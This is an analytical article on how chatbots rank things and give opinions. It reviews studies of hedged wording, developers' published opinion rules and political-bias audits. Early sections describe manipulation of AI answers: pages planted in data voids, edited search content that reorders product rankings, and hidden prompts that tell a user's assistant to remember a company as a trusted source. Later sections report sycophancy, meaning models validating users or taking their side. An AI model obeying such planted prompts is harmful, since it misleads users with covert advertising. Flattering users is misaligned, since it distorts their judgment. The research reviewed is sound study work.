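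Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data had previously shown almost no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a single page could easily dominate the results.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page claiming first place, but the chatbot still named Germain. Germain suspects that the original page had gained support from other websites, including the BBC article that exposed the hoax. A correction can therefore make a false ranking more prominent if a chatbot picks up the claim but misses the denial.

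Anyone who found the original page could have seen that its author had ranked himself first. When a chatbot repeated the ranking, a user might credit it to ChatGPT or Google, neither of which had an obvious interest in the result. The product's name could therefore hide the author's interest, whereas Grok's name pointed people toward the interested party.

### Planted content in ordinary recommendations

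Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how often this kind of influence works. They planted a single page for each of 56 data voids, which are topics with little reliable information online, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these topics. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, and in 42.3% when it was on an established website or on a new one that the researchers had submitted to search engines.

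When the chatbots used planted content, they usually linked to it. They used it with a link in 28.6% of all responses and without one in 1.0%. But readers can't tell from a link that someone planted the page, and the chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

Ordinary product recommendations are not data voids, since many pages compete to influence them, but they can still be manipulated. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) edited the content that search results supplied to four models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, and moved a chosen product to first place in 80.3% of tests across 15 product categories. The result shows how easily edited content can change a ranking once a model reads it, but not how easily a seller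 could get that content into the search results.

Companies are already trying to influence what AI models recommend. Germain cited a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best of" questions cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 promotional prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. The prompts told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

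Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. If an attempt worked, it would change only the answers given to the person who had clicked the button. That person could quote "what the AI recommends" in good faith, even though someone else who asked the same question would get a different recommendation.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Microsoft says it has added protections to its Copilot assistant and could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours. Google now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" in its definition of spam. It may lower the ranking of sites that break its spam rules or remove them from search results.

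PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates that wording to May 2026 and warns that Google has sometimes been slow to enforce new spam rules. Google describes the wording as a clarification of existing policy, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. A rule against spam doesn't settle the harder case of a company that honestly believes its product is the best and publishes its reasons.

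### When Grok criticised its owner

Ten months before Grok called Musk the greatest person in modern history, it told users that he was not a good person. Its reasons included labour practices at Musk's companies and his spreading of misinformation. Morris (2025) reported the answers for Fortune in *Is Elon Musk a good person?* and wrote that Grok had "turned on him once again".

That phrase makes Grok sound like a disloyal employee, and people often find criticism from an insider especially credible. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some hearsay on the grounds that a reasonable person would not say something so damaging to their own interests unless they believed it was true.

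The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the criticism would be if it were true than if it were false. Suppose that someone starts out thinking an accusation is as likely to be true as false. For illustration:

- An employee would make the accusation 30% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. Hearing it raises the probability that it is true to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02) ≈ 94%.
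- A chatbot would produce the accusation 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Reading it raises the probability to only 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.40) = 60%.

The employee's statement is strong evidence because they could be fired for a false accusation. Grok faces no such risk, and what it writes about Musk depends on its training, its instructions, the search results and the wording of the question. If many websites repeat a false accusation, a chatbot may repeat it too, regardless of who owns the chatbot.

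The inference has some merit if the owner's influence makes criticism less likely, because an accusation might then need unusually strong support in the model's sources to appear at all. The edit to Grok's instructions and Finke and Casper's results make this plausible for xAI. The same reasoning gives no extra weight to Gemini's criticism of Google, because Finke and Casper found no sign that Google's models protect the company.

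A company can also benefit when its chatbot criticises the owner, because the criticism makes the chatbot look independent. Musk advertises Grok as truth-seeking, and its occasional insults of him support that image.

Whether Musk is a good person is partly a question of values, so even a sincere insider could not settle it. But readers can check whether his posts were false, and if they were, it doesn't matter that his own chatbot made the accusation.

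## Experiments on how wording changes trust in a model's answer

A chatbot's name, owner and phrasing can all affect how people receive its answers. Phrasing is the easiest to change, since a developer can instruct a model to open with "I'm not sure, but" or to explain itself at length. Much of the evidence comes from questions with correct answers, so it applies more directly to wording that expresses uncertainty than to wording that marks an answer as subjective.

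### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of expressing uncertainty. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chosen the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

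One group saw answers that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In a second group, half of the answers instead began by expressing uncertainty in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half began by expressing uncertainty impersonally, with phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical. A fourth group saw no AI answers, so its rate of agreement with the AI is how often people reached the same answer without seeing the AI's.

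| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| First-person hedging | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedging | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | Not asked | 74.2% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedging significantly lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedging had smaller effects in the same directions, but none was statistically significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of these three measures, so the results do not establish that first-person wording works better. The groups did differ in willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 after first-person hedging and 3.36 after impersonal hedging.

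Comparing hedged and plain answers within each group complicates the result. People in the impersonal group agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the plain ones, a significant difference. People in the first-person group agreed with 73.4% and 79.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that a hedge makes people doubt the particular answer it introduces is therefore stronger for the impersonal wording.

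Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. Hedging helped because the system was wrong half the time and people agreed with it too often. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If the AI is right with probability *p*, a hedge placed at random helps on average only if:

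(52.0 − 43.6) × (1 − *p*) > (92.2 − 89.2) × *p*, so *p* < 0.74

The same calculation for impersonal hedging gives a threshold of 0.57. The underlying estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that random hedging would make people less accurate if the system were usually right, as current chatbots are on many questions.

Participants also explained why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. Among those who saw the impersonal wording, 51.5% attributed it to conflicting information, unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of those who saw the first-person wording. The first-person group more often attributed it to the system's own limitations (20.7% versus 7.4%). A few people suspected that the system was trying to seem thoughtful or to avoid liability.

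Microsoft uses the first-person phrases as an example in its design guidance for AI products. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They defined a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer being correct. Chatbots do not normally display this probability, so readers have to judge from the text.

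In the first experiment, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the chance that the model was right.

In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the correct answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that readers could not get from the explanations.

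In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions gave no reasons and had a median of nine words. Readers' confidence rose with both the stated certainty and the length of the explanation.

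Long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' estimates were higher for the correct answer in 54% of pairs when they read long explanations, and in 57% when they read no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues found moderate statistical evidence that the two rates do not differ.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's probability. In these cases, readers were better at judging when the model was right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

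Length could affect trust in a ranking in the same way. Readers might trust a chatbot's ranking of ten cities more if it adds a paragraph of praise for each one, even though the praise gives them no more reason to accept the chatbot's criteria.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes an experiment in which people given a model's explanation were less confident in their judgments, right or wrong, than people given retrieved text. The same was true of people given a contrastive explanation, which argues both for and against a claim. When a claim has a correct answer, lower confidence in a right judgment is a drawback, but a careful answer about a matter of taste should perhaps leave people less confident.

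### Reasoning on display

Some chatbots also display a "chain of thought", the text that a model generates before its final answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* links this display to deference, but bases its argument on earlier research rather than a new experiment.

The paper argues that text such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence" resembles a person thinking, so people come to see the model as something that could make a judgment for them. But they hand the judgment over only if they also believe that the model is more capable than they are. Every human can think, but people do not ask just anyone to interpret a legal contract. The paper therefore states that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference.

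The displayed text may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Users often see only a summary written by a smaller model or a label such as "evaluating". The researchers conclude that developers and trainers should discourage people from asking models for reasons.

The evidence doesn't fully support that recommendation. Steyvers and colleagues' results fit the worry that more text increases trust, but their study tested explanations of answers the models had already chosen, not displayed chains of thought. Displayed reasoning might help readers judge a ranking, since it could show that the model gave low rents more weight than good weather. But it would help only if that criterion had actually affected the order, and a label such as "evaluating" doesn't show any criterion.

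### What models do when people disagree

Wording also matters when someone objects to an answer. Alnasser and colleagues studied stock objections by collecting 32,340 replies from 14 models and classifying what happened to the original claim. The models kept the claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%.

The tone of a reply did not reliably show whether the claim had changed. About 85% of replies validated the user, for example by praising or agreeing with them, and 32.7% contained an explicit apology. But 58.7% of the replies with an apology kept the original claim, so about one reply in five apologised without changing it (0.327 × 0.587 ≈ 0.19). Someone who reads only "You're absolutely right" might think that the AI had conceded, although the researchers did not test how readers understood the replies.

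The task in the study most like asking for an opinion was asking for advice. When users objected to advice, the models referred them to an outside expert or source in 28.3% of replies, compared with 5.7% for questions of fact. The rate was 57.3% for health advice but only about 14% for politics and religion, where values matter most and there is no obvious profession to refer users to.

How often models kept their advice also depended on the type of objection. They kept it 9.4 percentage points more often than their average for advice when its grounds were questioned, and 6.7 points less often when they were told they weren't qualified to give it. Neither objection included new information about the problem.

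The share of claims that the models softened is less certain than the share they dropped. An AI model classified the replies, and when two people independently classified a sample, they agreed on what had happened to the claim only 69% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about how much the claim had changed. The researchers used fixed versions of the models without web search, so the results may not describe how Grok behaves on X.

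The models were usually right to keep their first answers to the factual questions, because about 96% of those answers were correct. Rankings are different, because a model can reasonably change one even if the first wasn't a mistake, for example when someone objects that a list of cities ignores rent. But if the model changed the order after someone said only "That's baseless", that would suggest it did so because the user was displeased.

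### When flattery seems objective

People can also mistake agreement for impartiality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to treat a person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified, then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with it. The people it supported rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those it criticised, and were less willing to make amends.

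Some participants in this experiment or a similar one with written scenarios described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair". To find out how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4o search participants' written reflections for mentions of objectivity. It found them in 7% of reflections on flattering answers and 8% of those on unflattering ones, not a significant difference.

By this measure, flattery did not make the AI seem more objective, but an AI told to take the user's side seemed no less objective than one told to oppose them. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory because people may have thought the AI was objective without writing it down, so the 7% may be an undercount.

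Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in the *Science* version, which has the same title, that participants "frequently" described flattering models this way. "Frequently" is a strong word, since such descriptions appeared in 7% of reflections in the earlier version.

The *Science* version adds an experiment that measured the effect of attribution. In it, 801 people read the same replies to an imagined conflict and were told that either an AI or another person had written them. People rated the supposed human about one point higher for moral trust on a scale from 0 to 7, but the label did not significantly change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. This second result fits Gallegos and colleagues' finding that AI labels did not reduce persuasion.

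Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. The researchers measured this perception rather than assigning it, so participants may instead have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

Cheng and colleagues also compared a warm, friendly style with a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to people's judgments of the conflict, so removing the warmth from flattering answers may not reduce their influence. The experiments did not include replies that took no side, partly because people often took such replies as approval of the person who asked.

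### Discussing contested questions

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied topics closer to questions of value. They had 200 people discuss three policy statements, such as "A four-day workweek should become the standard", with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Two others were told to be agreeable, to different degrees, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

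People rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. They also trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 versus 4.26). But in separate tests, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline.

Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and this share did not differ significantly between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although the overall comparison of the four versions fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

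The instructions changed both the model's tone and how often it agreed, so the low ratings may reflect its tone or the disagreement itself. Calling one version "objective" is also problematic because these topics involve values as well as facts. Naveed and Fain did not measure whether people distinguished the model's objections about facts from its objections about values.

### From uncertainty to subjectivity

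None of these experiments measured how readers respond to a ranking, or compared phrases such as "in my view" and "this depends on what you value". Their results apply only partly to subjective answers, because lower confidence suits an uncertain answer but is not enough for a subjective one.

Suppose two people read a hedged ranking of the best cities. One may conclude that ChatGPT is unsure which city is best and ask Gemini instead. The other may realise that the order depends on how much rent matters and make a different list. Both would score low on measures of agreement and confidence, but only the second would have understood the answer.

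People's explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggest that impersonal wording is the better starting point for signaling that a question is subjective. "It's not clear" drew their attention to the question more often than "I'm not sure" did. This evidence is indirect because the experiment used medical questions, which have answers even when they are hard.

"In my view" marks a statement as opinion, but it could also make the statement more persuasive. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research that found first-person hedges such as "I feel like" persuade people more than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". The phrase may also suggest that a chatbot has a settled point of view, even though it might give a different answer if asked again.

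If a permanent disclaimer appears under every answer, whether it states a half-life or ranks cities, readers cannot use it to tell which answers depend on values. People may also stop noticing it. Kim and colleagues tested hedges on eight medical questions in one sitting, which cannot show whether a hedge still works after hundreds of answers, and they acknowledge that people may behave differently with repeated use. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general warning about AI bias had no detectable effect even when people had just read it.

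### An experiment on rankings

A direct test could use invented cities so that every participant has the same facts. Participants would see each city's scores for affordability and climate, say how much each criterion matters to them, and then read a ranking.

Suppose that city A scores 9 for affordability and 4 for climate, while city B scores 5 and 9. For someone who gives affordability 70% of the weight, A comes first:

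- City A: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5
- City B: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2

A ranking that gives climate 70% of the weight would put B first, by 7.8 to 5.5. If the participant reads that ranking and then chooses B, they may have decided that climate matters more, or they may have deferred to the ranking. Asking for their weights again would help show which happened. Someone who still gives affordability 70% but now chooses B has followed the ranking against their own stated criteria. A control group that saw no ranking would show how often people choose against their own weights anyway.

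Everyone else would see the same order in text of equal length, with one of four openings:

- "City B is the best."
- "I'm not sure, but city B seems the best."
- "In my view, city B is the best."
- "City B is the best if climate matters more to you than affordability."

Half of each group would read that a chatbot had produced the ranking, and the other half would read that a travel writer had. Comparing the halves would measure how much the attribution changes deference under each wording. With about 290 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deference from 20% to 30%.

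Researchers would also ask participants whether the cities have a correct order. If expressions of uncertainty do not convey subjectivity, "I'm not sure" should lower confidence in the ranking but leave many people believing that a correct order exists. The last opening should weaken that belief. To test whether people stop noticing such phrases, researchers could repeat the task over several weeks. Some participants would see the condition with every ranking, and others would see it only when the weights change the winner.

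A final stage could test what happens when people pass the answer on. Each participant would write a one-sentence post about the ranking, and new participants would read only that post. If most posts said "ChatGPT says city B is the best" regardless of which opening their writers had seen, careful wording would protect the person who asked but not people who heard about the answer later.

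## What AI developers tell their models about giving opinions

Researchers chose how an AI expressed doubt or disagreement in the experiments on wording, but developers make that choice for everyday chatbots when they train a model and write its instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google have published some of their rules. All four want their models to treat different political views fairly, but they differ on how readily a model should state a view of its own.

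### How OpenAI sorts questions

OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to take an objective point of view by default, and explains what that means for different kinds of question:

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Is the Earth flat? | Emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support |
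| Personal preference | What do you think of anchovy ice cream? | Chat casually and respect the user's taste |
| Contested moral question | Should euthanasia be legal? | Describe laws, norms and cultural views "without taking a stance" |
| Violation of fundamental rights | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong |

OpenAI is therefore less strict about casual preferences than about political or moral judgments. The user in the ice cream example has already said they like the flavour, so the example doesn't show whether the model may name a favourite of its own.

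This list has no category for rankings, many of which mix facts, tastes and moral values. The closest example is the question of whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI wants the model to explain who each option would suit, and rejects an answer that calls adoption "often considered the better choice", partly because the moralising tone might alienate people with good reasons to choose a breeder.

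Another rule requires the model to apply the same standards in similar cases. If Mike and Maria submit identical proofs, both should get the same score. A model that followed this rule when ranking people could not change its definition of fitness to suit Elon Musk.

OpenAI also tells its models how to respond when users demand a short answer. In one example, a user asks for only "Yes" or "No" on whether it would be okay to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war. The model should answer "Yes", because OpenAI sees no moral ambiguity in the question. In another example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model may flip "an imaginary coin" and announce the result. The user can see that the choice is arbitrary, but anyone who later reports that "ChatGPT said yes" can leave out the coin flip.

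OpenAI tells its model that when users press it to take a side, it should remind them that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's view. This reminder protects OpenAI from being quoted as the source of the opinion, but users still don't learn from it which criteria produced the answer.

OpenAI's main reason for these rules is respect for users' own reasoning. It calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that more intelligent models would still need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another.

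OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This definition of honesty covers uncertainty better than it covers subjective choices, such as which criteria to use when ranking two cities.

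The update also changed some default behaviours and removed most of the detailed style advice, so individual examples may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One new passage warns against a model that "privately decides" what a user really wants. The model can raise something the user may have overlooked, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. A chatbot could therefore point out that a list of cities ignores rent, but it should not reorder the list without saying so because it assumes the user would care about rent.

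Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an earlier update, in August 2026, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, someone who asks why a certain town is the most racist in Britain is relying on such a premise.

### Anthropic, xAI and Google

Anthropic calls its main document for Claude a constitution. The version published in January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, all of whom serve people with opposing views. It says Claude should give balanced information on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion, and should generally not volunteer its own opinion. If asked for its opinion, Claude may decline to give it without denying that it has one.

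One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude has many users, so nudging them all toward a political view could make a whole society's opinions more alike. A person who does the same with friends affects only a few people. Anthropic also values honesty and warns against "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy. It wants Claude to state well-established facts plainly even when they are unwelcome. Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action.

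The instructions Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 allow the model to give a longer answer when a user demands a yes, a no or another very short reply about a contested issue or public figure. Claude may also explain why a short reply would be inappropriate.

xAI's published instructions for Grok 4, from July 2025, contained a similar exception. If a user asked a subjective political question while "forcing a certain format or partisan response", Grok could ignore the restriction. The exception covered only political questions, so it would not have applied to a demand for the name of the best footballer. xAI also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, which gave it more freedom to reach a conclusion than OpenAI or Anthropic gave their models.

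In its public description of its approach to the Gemini app, Google says Gemini should respond with a range of views if users ask for an opinion without sharing their own.

### When a user demands a name

OpenAI lets users override some of its rules, including the default that its models be objective. It says that only explicit instructions can change this default, so that a model does not drift away from objectivity during a conversation. For example, a user can openly ask for an argument against tall buildings and get one.

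The rule is harder to apply when someone demands a choice without supplying a point of view. On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, tested this by asking AI models whom to vote for in US midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which required one name and included the instruction, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

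Convovo sent the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and to Grok 4.7 through their APIs. Both models could search the web. The researchers asked about each of 479 races three times, and 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts behind most of this table:

| Result | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers | 13 | 24 |
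| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. As a share of all answers, including refusals, those figures fall to 75% for GPT and 66% for Grok. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) doesn't say in its headline that the 92% covers only answers naming a major-party candidate, though the rest of the headline mentions that the researchers forced the models to choose.

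Neither model seems to have been picking the likely winner or following local opinion. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Their choices weren't random either. Picking between the two parties at random with equal odds would have given GPT about 556 Democrats out of 1,111 major-party picks, but it named 1,082.

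Web searches may explain part of Grok's pattern. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. In a follow-up test without search, where the prompt listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Convovo had changed both search access and the information in the prompt, so it is unclear from 林's figures which change made Grok refuse.

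According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), the researchers also found that some requests to Grok contained additional instructions that users could not see. Grok's choices may therefore reflect its training, its search results, those instructions or some combination of them.

The Model Spec does not make clear whether GPT broke OpenAI's rules. The user explicitly asked for a choice, which can override the default of neutrality. But the user did not ask for a Democrat's point of view, and OpenAI forbids its models to steer people toward an agenda of the model's own. A model that must choose without information about the user's values has to take its criteria from another source.

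### How developers measure bias

OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. An AI grader scored the answers for five faults:

- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
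- escalating a user's charged language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The remaining bias most often took one of the first three forms, and emotionally charged liberal prompts produced the most of it. The evaluation counts "I think taxes should rise" as a fault even if the reasoning is sound and the user asked for an opinion.

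OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers answers on all subjects, including recipes and homework. If, for example, one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of the political answers showed signs of bias.

Anthropic's November 2025 test measures whether a model treats requests from opposing sides alike. Each pair of prompts sets the same task from two political positions, such as an essay defending Democratic health policy and one defending Republican health policy. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged.

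Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used one of the models it was testing, its own, as the grader, although it checked the results by having GPT-5 grade them too.

A model can do well on this test and still choose the same party in nearly every race. The test's prompts specify which side to argue for, and a model passes if it argues both sides equally well. Convovo's prompt required the models to choose a side themselves. Grok 4's score of 96% is therefore consistent with a later Grok's preference for Republicans, even if nothing changed between the versions.

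In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the pages the site checked did not give the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for this result. The site then tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own. A judge model from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs.

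That result is consistent with Anthropic's score but can't confirm it. With only 36 pairs, even a perfect result would fit a true rate as low as about 90%, and 34 successes would fit any rate from about 81% to 99%. The Stochastic Parrot's test also had a different design, so it doesn't measure the same rate as Anthropic's.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader test of whether OpenAI's models follow the rules in its Model Spec. The test covers as many rules as possible, with a few scenarios for each. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, but acknowledges that older models lose some points because the test applies newer rules. It also states that its current models do not fully follow the Spec.

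### What the US government asks of the models it buys

President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that set two conditions for language models bought by federal agencies. The first is "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality", which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour.

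The order allows answers that state a judgment, but it tells developers not to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A company can meet the second condition partly by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts. Agencies must obtain basic documentation, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

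These rules apply to government purchases, so they affect public chatbots only if a company uses the same model or policy for both. They would also be hard to apply to Convovo's prompt, because the user asked for a recommendation but not for a particular party, and a lopsided result does not show that the developer intended it. Under the order, models should acknowledge uncertainty, but they are not required to explain that an answer depends on values.

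### Does reticence hide a judgment?

The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused to answer Convovo's question. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, an OpenAI spokesperson argued that the refusals matter because most people use the app. The spokesperson also said that ChatGPT is objective by default, and that the study used a developer interface with a prompt that explicitly required the model to choose a candidate.

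Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' refusals, and that the resulting recommendations largely matched those from the APIs. He was more concerned about less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. A model that refuses to name a candidate might still favour one through the issues it discusses and the websites it searches.

Parikh's argument is plausible, but the study did not test it. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a consistent winner, as it could in the audit of ChatGPT's views on places. The election results show that the models leaned in opposite directions when pressed, but not how much those leanings affect an ordinary answer about housing or taxes.

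OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, calling refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" because silence favours the status quo. It wants its models to engage with such topics without taking sides. But deciding which questions need neutrality is also a judgment. OpenAI tells its models to condemn slavery and to stay neutral on euthanasia. Few people would object to either instruction, but many disputes are about whether an issue should be treated like slavery or like euthanasia.

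A refusal can also mislead people about the model. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, one acceptable answer in the 2025 Spec begins, "I don't have any opinions on that". Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as an opinion. But if the model would pick the same side almost every time when pressed to choose, the answer makes it sound more impartial than it may be. Anthropic's approach is more candid because Claude can decline to share an opinion without denying that it has one.

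OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. However, it lets other developers instruct a model to oppose affirmative action, and acknowledges that users may not know. A quote from "GPT" in another developer's app might therefore reflect that developer's instructions.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" as the goal for AI answers on controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, argues that "objectivity" is not a coherent enough goal.

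Suppose that 80% of the left and 40% of the right approve of one answer, while 65% of each side approve of another. The second answer is better under Stray's definition, even though more of the left approve of the first. Researchers could test this by asking people on each side whether they approve of an answer, without first deciding which position is correct.

The definition works best when a debate has recognisable sides. A ranking of cities may divide people by income, age, climate preferences and family size, so it isn't obvious which groups' approval should be equal. Equal approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both sides might approve of an answer that repeats a mistake they share.

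## Five ways a model could answer a ranking question

Developers' published rules mostly concern politics and morals, but people also ask chatbots questions such as "Who is the greatest player?" Suppose that a sport has three leading candidates, A, B and C. A model could answer in at least five ways:

| Kind of answer | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't say who the greatest player is." |
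| Ranking with a disclaimer | "1. A, 2. B, 3. C. AI can make mistakes." |
| The model's own view | "I'd pick A, because nobody else has played as well at their best." |
| Conditional ranking | "A had the best peak, B lasted longest and C won the most titles, so it depends which of those counts most for you." |
| Report of variation | "Across 100 runs, this model put A first 62 times." |

### Refusing to rank

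A model that refuses to rank gives nobody a verdict to quote and doesn't show millions of users the same favourite. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways for an AI to approach neutrality. It rates refusal well for safety, clarity and fairness, but poorly for usefulness and for users' freedom to get the information they want.

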